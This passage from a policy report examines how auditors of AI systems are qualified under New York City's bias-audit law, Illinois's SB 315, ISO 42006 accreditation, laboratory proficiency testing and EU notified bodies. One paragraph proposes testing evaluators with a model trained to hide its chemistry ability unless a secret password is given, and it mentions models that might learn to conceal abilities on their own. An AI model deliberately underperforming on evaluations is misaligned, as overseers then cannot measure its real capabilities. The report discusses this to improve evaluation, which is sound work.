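| Some selection rates contradicted the auditor's own figures | Auditors' skill or care | Yes |
| Some audits used random scores | Auditors' skill or honesty, and loose rules on test data | Yes, if the test covered the choice of data |

Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that lobbying by employers and AI vendors helped narrow its scope. The data problem arose partly because the law puts its duties on employers, while the vendors that sell the software often hold the data. Confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors kept some auditors from getting the records they needed, and would have been an obstacle for better-qualified auditors too. One auditor described having to be fairly aggressive with a vendor to get the records.

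Sometimes poor data and poor auditing were hard to separate. One interviewee described a client that had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. The client caused the problem, but a competent auditor would reject the assumption because it contains no information about whom the tool selected. Another auditor said that the city's guidance barely mentioned how to sample data, so someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave excellent results. An examination might catch auditors who don't know how to sample, but it would not prevent deliberate cheating.

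A licensing scheme would therefore have left most of New York's problems in place. Still, some auditors made serious mistakes in work that requires little more than counting and division. Reviewing a frontier developer takes far more judgement, and outsiders would find the mistakes harder to spot. Anyone who knows the formula can question an impact ratio of 1.33 in a published table, but a reader of a redacted safety audit probably couldn't tell that the auditor had counted ten failed attacks, each reworded 20 times, as 200 separate failures.

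### Illinois's substitutes for certification

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to follow a published safety framework or hire an outside auditor until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require such audits every year. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

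Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, avoids several of New York's mistakes. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company can't avoid the law by saying that it gives a model's output little weight. The developer holds the records itself and must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations, compared with $500 to $1,500 a day in New York.

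Illinois requires more of the auditor than New York City does, but no official checks the auditor's qualifications before the work begins. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The law doesn't specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate this competence, but in practice it will be the developer, which chooses and pays the auditor. The FRONTIER Act, later introduced in Congress, sets a similar competence test for compliance auditors.

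The law relies mainly on disclosure instead. The auditor's report must list the people who worked on the audit, describe its methods and the information it examined, and set out any conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them. The lead auditor must sign it to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

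Each disclosure could expose a weak auditor, but only if somebody qualified reads it. A virologist can see from a list of names that nobody on the team has worked with viruses, although the law does not require the auditor to list qualifications. A description of methods could reveal that the auditor accepted the developer's test scores without rerunning any tests. But developers are allowed to redact trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety, which may well include the methods for checking a biological safeguard.

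The signature gives one identifiable person a reason to be careful. Its legal force is less clear, because the law's own penalties fall on the developer and nobody can bar a bad auditor from further work. The Attorney General could perhaps argue that a developer that hired an incompetent auditor had not had the audit the law requires. That would give developers a good reason to choose auditors carefully, but no official body would consider an auditor's competence until a court did so after the audit.

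Another provision may make poor auditing harder to detect. To protect confidential information, a developer can require the auditor to examine documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions have sound security reasons, but an auditor who couldn't take notes may have little to give another auditor who wants to repeat the work.

SB 315 requires only a compliance review, so it might seem not to need certified experts. An accountant could check many of the promises in a company's framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, said a company could do everything its framework promised, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky, according to a Capitol News Illinois story republished by WTOP News.

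However, the audit must cover every requirement in the same section of the law, and one of them forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose the invented company states that its classifier makes misuse extremely unlikely, and cites the 200 failed attacks as evidence. To decide whether that is misleading, the auditor has to know that the attacks amounted to only about ten independent trials. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor must also judge what a reasonable developer would have known. On a plain reading, SB 315 therefore requires much of the technical judgement that an adequacy review needs.

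### What "generally accepted" could mean

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name any standards or appoint anyone to choose them. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected in committee that private auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions without national standards or certifications. TechNet's members have an interest in avoiding audits, but Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, also found no universally accepted criteria for frontier systems.

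The phrase could refer to general standards for auditing and assurance. At least one organisation in New York followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial audits, together with another organisation's draft criteria for bias audits. A general standard can define the auditor's role and duties, but not how much elicitation is enough to show that a model can't help make a virus, so an auditor could follow one closely and still approve a poor test.

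It could also mean whatever most AI auditors do. That would be risky in a new field, where a practice may be common only because it is cheap. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* had to derive its own criteria from the text of New York's law. Other auditors could derive different criteria, and clients could then choose the auditor with the easiest ones. If enough clients did so, those criteria might become the accepted ones.

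A stricter reading would accept only practices that auditors could defend to independent experts, such as having someone outside the developer mark a sample of the model's answers. A court might adopt this reading, but it would need expert witnesses to say which practices qualify, and they would probably come from the same small group of people who do the audits. Illinois also lets a developer comply through a federal law that the state recognises as equivalent, provided that law requires audits at least as strict, so a federal standard could eventually give the phrase a definite meaning.

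### Speed, supply and learning

So far, there is only weak evidence that skipping certification lets a legislature start audits sooner, though in principle it can. New York City began enforcing its law about 20 months after passing it, following two delays, even though it had no auditors to examine. Illinois left almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits, which might have been long enough to write at least a basic test for auditors.

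The argument about supply is stronger. Auditors in Illinois don't have to wait for an official to process an application, so a capable new team can sell its services as soon as it meets the experience requirement. SB 315 also lets individual auditors work despite conflicts of interest if the report discloses them, although neither the auditing organisation nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This could allow more former employees of AI companies to take part. But open entry does not guarantee a wide choice. In New York, where almost anyone could be an auditor, three firms produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Low demand may partly explain this, since so few employers published audits.

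Supporters can also argue that nobody will know how to test auditors until auditors have done some work. One interviewee in New York compared the law to a first pancake, which is always bad but has to come before the better ones. In a 2024 passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic similarly wrote that nobody yet knew which standards AI systems should meet, and that the way to find out was to prototype a testing regime and gather evidence. By June 2026, Anthropic wanted governments to publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them.

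New York provides some support for this view. Several auditors said the law had given companies an incentive to adopt better practices for managing AI, and one said the audits made sure companies had a single document about their AI system. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, used published audits to identify best practices and problems with the required metrics. They work for Eticas.ai, which built software to help employers comply, so they had a commercial reason to study the audits, but this is the kind of learning supporters hope for. The law also led to the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found mistakes.

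It is less clear that the auditors learned from those mistakes. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023, but only 13 had a counterpart from 2024. Almost all the later reports used the same auditor and type of data as before, and some appeared to reuse data from the same period. Some employers or auditors erased the earlier audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The city kept no public collection of audits, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and preparing audits that a regulator could have asked employers to submit.

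Illinois officials should find it easier to learn from the audits, because they will receive a copy of every report. The state's emergency management agency must also publish an annual report, starting by 1 January 2029, that includes any changes it recommends to the law. The agency could compare how different auditors examined similar safeguards and use the differences to write a test of auditors' competence. The law does not require this, and the agency would first have to hire or borrow people who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

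## Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006

Illinois could build on an existing test of auditors, because accreditation bodies already examine the firms that certify how companies manage AI. These bodies use three international standards. ISO 42001 describes how a company should manage its AI through policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular internal checks. ISO 17021-1 sets rules for certifiers of all management systems. ISO 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit companies against ISO 42001.

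### What a certifier's staff must know

Under ISO 17021-1, a certifier must decide what knowledge and skills each job requires, check that its staff have them, and show that its checks work. A competent evaluator must watch each new auditor conduct an audit. But the standard also applies to certifiers of environmental and quality management, so it cannot specify what an AI auditor should know.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the people who audit AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist that India's accreditor of certifiers issued in April 2026, lists its requirements clause by clause. Every auditor needs a university-level education or its equivalent, at least four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI systems. Auditors must also complete at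 least 24 hours of training and have done at least ten days of auditing or three audits of management systems in the past five years.

Auditors need little AI experience to qualify. A data protection specialist with five years' experience, the last year of it on a company's chatbot, could qualify by taking the course and joining three audits. A researcher with ten years' experience training frontier models would need the same course and audits, despite knowing more about AI.

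ISO 42006 requires each auditor to understand basic AI concepts, ISO 42001 and the client's line of business. Because one person may not have every skill, the team can pool its knowledge of machine-learning methods, data quality, bias and risk assessment. Together, the auditors must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the client's management system.

Team leaders need supervised experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO 42001 audits. Few such people existed when the standard came out, so for up to two years after the year of publication, audits of information security management can count instead. A licensing scheme for reviewers of safety plans would need a similar allowance so that the first lead reviewers could qualify.

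People at the certifier other than the auditors review the audit report and decide whether the client gets its certificate. Reviewers need the same minimum education and experience as the auditors, along with knowledge of the subjects the audit team must cover. The decision-maker can have more general knowledge if someone else did the review, but ISO 17021-1 still requires decision-makers to understand the standard and to have shown that they can evaluate an audit's results.

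Other rules in ISO 42006 protect the auditors' judgement. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It can contract individual experts but may not outsource an audit to another organisation. Before the audit, it must ask whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data, and must not proceed if the missing material would prevent an adequate audit. California's AB 1405 is more lenient, since it requires a registered auditor only to disclose important gaps in access.

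ISO 42006 lets each certifier decide how well its staff must know each subject. The required knowledge of machine learning might range from a day's course to a doctorate. The accreditor has to judge whether the certifier's requirements are high enough.

### One applicant's path

Suppose the twelve-person firm from the Californian example, with its seven machine-learning engineers, wants to certify companies against ISO 42001. It must first choose a scope, including the technical areas it will cover. ISO 42006 allows a certifier to define these areas by type of AI (such as computer vision or language processing), by use (such as healthcare or fraud detection), or by both. A narrow scope requires fewer experts. ANAB, the main American accreditor in this field, publishes the names of its applicants and promises to consider comments that arrive within 30 days, so a former client who had seen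 poor work could warn ANAB.

Document review comes next. NABCB's checklist has more than a hundred rows, nearly all for separate clauses, and the applicant enters the number of the document that addresses each one. NABCB's assessors then mark each row yes or no and add comments, and the form has room for two rounds of replies. Suppose the firm cites its Procedure 7 for selecting auditors, under which the manager approves anybody with a good CV. The assessor should mark "no", because ISO 17021-1 requires a competent person to watch the auditor at work. This review catches missing rules, but the firm could buy a good manual from a consultant. The plans in the federal licensing bill have the same weakness.

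Assessors can check at the certifier's office whether it follows its manual. ISO 17021-1 requires a certifier to keep records on each client, including the audit reports, its reasons for the length of the audit, its decision and evidence that the auditors were competent. An assessor can pick one client and ask who led the audit, why the certifier thought two days were enough, and who reviewed the report.

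This firm would probably have trouble with the personnel files. Its engineers may know far more about AI than ISO 42006 requires, but if none of them has audited a management system, none can serve as an auditor. They could advise the audit team as technical experts, but an auditor would have to accompany them.

The firm's existing business might be a problem too. A certifier may not carry out internal audits for a client it certifies, even if it calls the work an inspection or an assessment. If an accreditor decided that testing a developer's models counted as an internal audit, the firm would have to choose between doing that testing and certifying the developer's management system.

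The accreditor also watches the firm audit a real client, which is better evidence than any file. The assessor can see whether the auditors choose their own sample of records or accept whatever the client hands them, and whether they notice when an engineer's account contradicts the log. But auditors are likely to take more care than usual while their accreditor is watching. The assessor doesn't know what is wrong with the client either, so the audit will look fine if the assessor and the auditors miss the same fault.

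Once the firm has corrected any shortcomings, the accreditor decides whether to accredit it and for what scope, and then continues to check it. For example, IAS (2026), another American accreditor, issued Bureau Veritas's Indian company a certificate with a four-year cycle, subject to periodic assessments and the correction of any problems they reveal. An accreditor can also suspend or withdraw accreditation before the cycle ends. ANAB's *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory* lists suspensions, which are temporary, separately from withdrawals, some of which the certifiers request themselves.

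### BSI and the other accredited certifiers

BSI, Britain's national standards body and also a commercial certifier, went through a process like this with the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). UKAS ran a pilot for ISO 42001 and was still working out what its own assessors needed to know while it processed the first applications. It later set up a technical advisory committee, contracted outside specialists, and watched certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. By September 2025, seven certifiers, including BSI, were close to accreditation, and 12 more were going through the process.

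On 17 November 2025, BSI (2025) announced that it had been accredited by UKAS, as well as by the Dutch accreditor, Raad voor Accreditatie. UKAS says it assessed BSI's technical capability and management system during the pilot and afterwards. BSI announced only the result, not which parts of the assessment it found difficult. If an established accreditor needed outside specialists for this, California's agency will probably need more of them.

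BSI also convened the British experts who contributed to ISO 42006. When it published the British edition in July 2025, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. The warning may well be fair, since BSI reports that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, many of them AI developers. But BSI profits if customers insist on accredited certifiers, which is a good reason for a separate body to decide whether BSI itself is competent.

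BSI was the first certifier UKAS accredited for ISO 42001, but certifiers elsewhere had been accredited earlier. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reported in September that Canada's accreditor had approved MHM Advisory, and DEKRA (2025) announced its accreditation by ANAB on 4 November. ANAB has also accredited DQS (2026) and Perry Johnson Registrars. UKAS has also accredited LRQA and, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), ISOQAR. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) reports an accreditation from Italy.

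With BSI, that makes eight certifiers. A ninth, Schellman, certified the management of IBM's Granite language models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). Nine is a minimum, because each accreditor keeps its own list and no worldwide total seems to be public. The field is small compared with the 7,513 accredited certifiers of all kinds of management systems that IAF (2025), the international association of accreditors, counted at the end of 2024. It is still growing, with six applicants for ISO 42001 on ANAB's list in November 2026.

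Most of the nine are established certifiers that have added AI to their other services, and none is among OpenAI's four assessors. So far, accreditation seems to have equipped management auditors to assess AI, but it has not brought in many of the people who test frontier models.

### What an ISO 42001 audit can miss

ISO 42001 assesses how an organisation governs AI rather than how well a product performs (Lagonsin, 2026, *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*). ISO 42006 requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling.

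Suppose the invented company applies for certification. The auditor asks how it assesses the risks of a new model, and the company produces a written procedure. The auditor sees from the records that staff ran the 150 questions ten times each, that a named manager compared the score with the threshold, and that the company investigated a test that finished late. The auditor can confirm that the company has a process for evaluating risk and follows it. Such an audit might catch a classifier that had stopped covering part of the traffic. But the auditor could finish the audit without learning that the questions came from a microbiology textbook, or that the 200 failed attacks were ten ideas in different wordings.

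A demanding auditor could go further. ISO 42006 requires the audit to determine whether the management system is effective and whether the client has identified the controls its risks require. A certifier could treat biological misuse as a technical area and bring in a virologist. But the standard does not mention elicitation or tests for dangerous capabilities among the subjects auditors must know, so a team could meet its requirements without being able to judge whether such a test was sound.

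ISO 17021-1 also requires auditors to tie each failure to a specific requirement, and bars them from suggesting its cause or a solution. An auditor who thought the biology test was too easy would need to find a clause it breached, then leave the company to fix the test. The ban on suggesting solutions prevents auditors from later approving their own advice. AB 1405, by contrast, asks auditors to suggest remedies where appropriate, so a Californian auditor following both would have to word the report carefully.

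### Inspectors and laboratories

Accreditors use other standards for bodies that examine things more directly. ISO 17020 covers inspection bodies, such as firms that check lifts and pressure vessels, and ISO 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories. Both are older and more widely used than ISO 42006, and in some ways they suit frontier AI better.

| Standard | Whom it covers | What an accreditor looks for | Closest job at an AI developer |
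|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 17021-1 with ISO 42006 | Certifiers of AI management | Trained auditors, sound procedures and separate decision-makers | Compliance review |
| ISO 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspectors who know the technology, how people use it and what defects can arise | Adequacy review |
| ISO 17025 | Testing laboratories | Methods that suit their purpose, estimates of uncertainty and results that agree with other laboratories' | Testing a model |

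An inspector can examine a design as well as a finished product, and can use professional judgement when the requirements are general. This is close to what an adequacy reviewer does with a safety plan. A requirement such as "the plan must keep the risk of a biological attack acceptably low" would be too vague for a checklist, but an inspector could apply it if experts broadly agreed on what it meant. There are no accepted criteria for frontier models, as Brundage and colleagues found, whereas lift inspectors have a century of accidents to learn from.

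ISO 17025 would set stricter requirements for the invented company's biology test. A laboratory has to show that its method suits the purpose, so it would need evidence that a high score on the 150 questions predicts real help for a novice. It might compare several models' scores with how much each model helped volunteers in a supervised laboratory trial. If the scores and the help were unrelated, the test would be invalid however carefully the laboratory ran it. The laboratory would also need to report how much the score varied with question wording or the choice of prompt, which would make weak elicitation easier to detect.

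### Proficiency testing

Laboratories also undergo proficiency testing, which would be very useful for AI. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers with a value it already knows. Under ISO 17025, laboratories are expected to take part where suitable tests exist.

Suppose the organiser prepares water with 10 micrograms of lead per litre and treats 0.5 micrograms as the normal spread of competent results. A laboratory that reports 11.5 is 1.5 micrograms too high, which is three times the normal spread. By the usual convention, a result within two times the spread is satisfactory, and if a result is off by three times or more, the laboratory must find out what went wrong. The accreditor doesn't need to be better at chemistry than the laboratory, because the organiser knows how much lead it put in the water.

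An organiser could test skill in elicitation in much the same way. It could train a model to hide its ability in chemistry unless the prompt contained a secret password. Suppose the model scores 80% with the password. Without it, one testing body raises the score to 75%, while another gets 40% and concludes that the model is weak. The organiser can tell which body is better at elicitation, although it might be harder to elicit the abilities of a model that had learned to hide them by itself.

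Plan review has no chemical sample, but an organiser could use a safety plan with planted faults, like the trial suggested above for California's applicants. Suppose it plants ten faults and sets a pass mark of eight. If a reviewer finds each fault with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of finding exactly *k* of them is

10! / (*k*! (10 − *k*)!) × *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

A reviewer passes by finding eight, nine or ten. For a good reviewer (*p* = 0.9), the chances of these results are 19.4%, 38.7% and 34.9%, which add up to a 93% chance of passing. For a weak reviewer (*p* = 0.6), they are 12.1%, 4.0% and 0.6%, or 17% in total.

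That is a fairly good test, but its value depends on who applies. If only one applicant in five is good, about 19 good reviewers and 13 weak ones will pass out of every 100 applicants, so roughly four in ten of the bodies the state approves will be weak. Retakes make this worse, because a weak reviewer who can sit three different versions of the test has a 42% chance of passing at least once.

More faults would help. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 16, the good reviewer passes 96% of the time and the weak one 5%. But the test would take longer, and somebody would have to write twice as many faults.

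The calculation also assumes that a reviewer is equally good at finding every fault. Suppose two of the ten faults concern virology. An applicant with no virologist could miss both and still pass by finding the other eight. To test whether an applicant could review a plan about biological weapons, the organiser would have to set a separate pass mark for biology and include enough biology faults to make the result meaningful.

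The marking must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence in the plan would find all ten faults without any skill. The organiser could deduct marks for objections to sound parts of the plan, or ask reviewers to explain their objections. Explanations would reveal more, but an expert would have to mark them.

### Why realistic faults are hard to write

The organiser of a lead test knows the right answer because it measured the lead. An organiser that writes faults into a safety plan has to decide what counts as a fault, and competent reviewers may disagree. Some might think 400 hours of attacks on a classifier far too few, while others might think that enough for a model with modest abilities. The organiser could show the faults to a panel of experts and keep only those that nearly all of them recognised, but that would remove many of the hard judgements that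 adequacy reviewers are needed to make.

For some chemical tests, the organiser treats the participating laboratories' typical answer as correct. This would be risky for plan review. If most other reviewers had missed METR's point about a gradual speed-up at Anthropic, an organiser marking by consensus could have counted it as a false alarm.

Omissions like the one METR noticed are especially hard to plant. Every plan leaves out many things, most of them rightly, so the writer has to remove all trace of one danger and be sure that it matters more than the others the plan ignores. The writer may also leave out something important by accident. An applicant might then find a real fault that isn't on the marking sheet, so the markers need enough expertise to recognise it.

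A realistic fault often has to appear in several places. To simulate a classifier that was off for three weeks, for example, the organiser has to alter the traffic logs, monitoring reports and incident list consistently, and perhaps brief an actor to play the engineer on duty. If the altered log has a clumsy gap, an applicant could find the fault by noticing the edit, which isn't the skill the test is meant to measure. A short written plan avoids this difficulty, but it tests only whether the applicant can read a plan critically, not whether they can search through records.

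The faults would also have to change often. Applicants will tell others what was on the test, and consultants will sell courses on passing it, so a fault may become useless after one or two sittings. Each new set must be about as hard as the last, or an applicant's result will depend on when they took the test. The people best able to write such faults work for the developers or for the bodies that would take the test.

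Test writers could save some work by using real mistakes. A diligent applicant would recognise the ones Anthropic has published, such as the gap in its classifier, but developers have presumably made others they haven't published. An organiser could ask for the original records in confidence, remove the company's name, and see which applicants found the mistake. Developers might be reluctant to give a government evidence of their mistakes, so a law that created such a test would probably have to require them to supply the records or protect them from penalties for what they supplied.

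## The European Union: notified bodies and outside evaluators of the largest models

In the European Union, a notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before companies sell them. An accredited certifier can become a notified body, and a notified body can keep an AI product off the market by refusing to certify it. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives notified bodies a role in approving some "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in medical devices. The Act has different rules for the largest general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers can follow a voluntary code under which they hire outside evaluators and are the first to judge whether those evaluators are qualified.

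### Which systems need a notified body

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) worked out who must assess each kind. They work for Germany's accreditation body, so they know the system well but may favour outside assessment.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
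|---|---|
| Part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment | Usually a notified body, as part of the product's assessment |
| Part of a product that needs no outside assessment | Nobody under the AI Act, because the product does not make the system high-risk |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions | The developer, if it has fully applied recognised technical standards; otherwise a notified body |
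| Systems for hiring, education and other listed uses | The developer |
| A general-purpose model on its own | Nobody under these rules; separate duties apply |

A developer of hiring software can assess its own product in the EU, while an employer in New York City needs an outside auditor to check the same software for bias. The European assessment covers much more, including data quality, accuracy and human oversight, but no outsider has to see it before the software goes on sale.

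A developer of a biometric system can assess itself only if the technical standards exist. The standards are late, and until they arrive, every such developer needs a notified body. The delay therefore creates work for notified bodies, which are scarce.

Jacobs and colleagues also object that the AI Act's rule for products does not account for the danger that AI may add to a product that previously needed no outside check. For example, European law exempts most custom-made medical devices from outside assessment, so custom software that advises doctors on treatment does not count as high-risk under this rule, even if a wrong decision could kill the patient.

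The AI Act's procedure for biometric systems covers both the technical documents and the developer's quality management, including how the developer monitors the system after sale. Jacobs and colleagues found that some of the older product procedures don't require an audit of quality management. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this audit mandatory for high-risk AI, whichever product procedure applies. The assessment should therefore show whether the developer would notice if its system began to fail.

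### What Article 31 requires

*Article 31* of the AI Act, published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a notified body to have the "requisite competence in the specific field" and enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available. Those staff must have knowledge and experience of the relevant types of AI, of data and computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the body uses outside experts, it must have enough expertise of its own to evaluate their work.

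This is stricter than California's SB 813, which lets an IVO "engage" experts without specifying for how long. Suppose the twelve-person firm from the Californian example wants to assess AI that reads X-rays, and hires two radiologists who each work ten days a year. An authority could reasonably decide that they are not permanently available. But Article 31 does not define "sufficient" either, so the authority must judge how many radiologists the firm needs and how well they must understand machine learning.

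The requirement to evaluate outside work is probably the most useful part of Article 31. In October 2026 TÜV SÜD, a German certifier, announced a partnership with QuantPi, a firm that tests AI systems, saying that few established procedures produce test results a certifier can use. QuantPi estimates a system's reliability, with confidence limits, without needing its internal parameters or training data. The partnership concerns machinery, which EU legislators moved to separate rules in July 2026, but a notified body for medical AI could make a similar arrangement. It would then need someone who could recognize that narrow confidence limits mean little if the test images came from one hospital with unusually good scanners.

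Article 31 also requires notified bodies to be independent of the developer, anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and the developer's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though they may use an assessed system if their own operations need it. An engineer who builds medical AI part-time therefore cannot also assess it for a notified body. Former developers are easier to recruit because Article 31 sets no fixed waiting period like the 12 months in California's AB 1405.

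### From application to withdrawal

A body applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. Its application describes the assessments it wants to do and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 29 Application of a conformity assessment body for notification*. The body must also attach its accreditation certificate or, if it has none, other documents that let the authority verify its competence.

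The authority may approve only bodies that meet Article 31. The Act requires it to have enough competent staff for this, but a country can also leave the assessment to its national accreditation body. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other documents. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the country and the applicant before deciding whether to allow the designation.

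The shorter wait is a good reason to get accredited first. For the Act's own procedure, the association of European accreditors recommends ISO 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. Jacobs and colleagues quote its reason, which is that the procedure examines technical documents as well as a management system. For some other product procedures, it recommends ISO 17021-1 with extra product knowledge, or the inspection standard, ISO 17020. Bodies that assess similar AI in different products may therefore face different tests of competence.

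Since July 2026, applicants have had to describe their scope with official codes, which the European Union added to the Act through the Digital Omnibus. There are separate sets of codes for product laws, biometric systems and technologies. A body that wanted to assess software for finding tumours in scans would list the codes for medical devices and for image and video systems. The codes should stop a body from using expertise in one field to win work in another, and SB 813 has nothing like them. But the codes are rather broad, and one technology code covers all generative AI. A body that had only examined a program that drafts radiology reports could therefore hold the same medical device and generative AI codes as one that knew how to test a chatbot for psychiatric patients.

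A designated body must keep its documents up to date so that the authority can monitor it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes the rules on withdrawal. If an authority has good reason to think that a body no longer qualifies, it must investigate and hear the body's side. If the failure is serious enough, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission must also investigate doubts about a body's competence, and can itself remove the designation if the country does not act.

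Withdrawing a body's designation is harder when there are few bodies. Certificates from a body that has lost its designation can remain valid for nine months, but only if the developer's national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. If only two bodies in Europe could assess emotion recognition, an authority might well give a weak one another chance because the other might not have enough staff to take over its work.

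### Few bodies and later deadlines

Countries have been able to designate notified bodies under the AI Act since August 2025. *Article 35* (AI Act Service Desk) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of them. As of autumn 2026, no organisation seems to have announced a designation, so there may still be none.

The nearest candidate is DEKRA, one of the certifiers accredited for ISO 42001. In March 2026, DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it to assess three kinds of biometric system under the Act. It described itself as "authorized" to do so, and the trade press repeated this. But accreditation only supports an application for designation, which a notifying authority must still grant. Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI was still working towards designation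 in October 2026 and that its assessment service for biometric systems was a pilot.

Many countries were slow to appoint the authorities that would consider applications. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that some had not formally appointed them a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. Germany, home to several of Europe's largest certifiers, needed a national law to implement the Act. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* reports that the country's upper house cleared that law only in July 2026. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, complained that legislators had left almost two years "largely unused".

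The Digital Omnibus then delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and biometrics by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The official reasons came close to citing a lack of capacity. In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission cited missing standards and delays in appointing authorities and designating conformity assessment bodies (the Act's general term for organisations that could become notified bodies). The final law mentions late standards and the "delayed establishment" of national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. Both texts describe a system that countries had not finished setting up, but neither says that Europe has too few people who can assess AI. That would be hard to know until authorities have examined a good number of applicants.

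In October 2025 Team-NB made the stronger claim that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. Its members would benefit from quick and easy designation, but they know how long the process can take.

The Omnibus makes designation easier for bodies that already assess other products. Where the product law allows it, they can submit one application and undergo one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. They can also reuse documents from earlier designations. This saves time on checks of things like insurance and impartiality, which hardly depend on the product. The simpler process could do harm if an authority treated a long record of assessing pacemakers as evidence of skill with machine learning.

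Existing bodies can assess AI in their products before they have an AI designation if an authority has already checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31. They must apply for the AI designation by 28 January 2028. The law's preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months. On that reading, it would expire about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect, and would mainly help companies that want an early assessment. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying, so a body could argue that it may continue assessing while its application is pending.

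### The medical device precedent

The EU has had a shortage of notified bodies before. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made existing bodies qualify again under stricter rules, and few were ready in time. In about 2023, the Commission expected 43 bodies for medical devices and 12 for diagnostic tests by the end of November, according to Citeline's *Commission Predicts 43 Notified Bodies Under MDR And 12 Under IVDR*. By then, legislators had already given manufacturers more time to comply.

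The number of bodies has grown since, but the queue remains long. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software to these bodies, reports 51 active bodies and more than 15,000 waiting applications. It also cites a Commission survey in which 71% of bodies reported that a medical device certificate took more than 13 months.

That is about 294 applications per body. Conformo.ai estimates that assessing technical documents takes six to ten weeks of a reviewer's time. If every application needed this assessment and a reviewer worked 46 weeks a year, the average body would have a backlog of 38 to 64 reviewer-years.

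More reviewers would remove only part of the delay. According to Conformo.ai, most of the 13 months passes while files go back and forth. A reviewer finds a gap, the manufacturer takes weeks to fill it, and the file rejoins the queue. Conformo.ai has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells a program that finds such gaps early, but the explanation is plausible. Some of the waiting still comes from the shortage of reviewers, since a file would not have to queue if someone were free to read it.

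Many AI products will go to these same bodies. Suppose a tenth of the waiting applications involved AI, and each needed two extra weeks of a machine learning specialist's time. The bodies would need 3,000 weeks of specialist time, or about 65 specialist-years. They would have to find those specialists while meeting binding time limits for medical device assessments, which start in February 2027. A body that is short of time and expertise may be tempted to check that a developer has written a section on data quality without checking whether the data are any good.

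### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Notified bodies do not approve general-purpose models themselves. The AI Act places special duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

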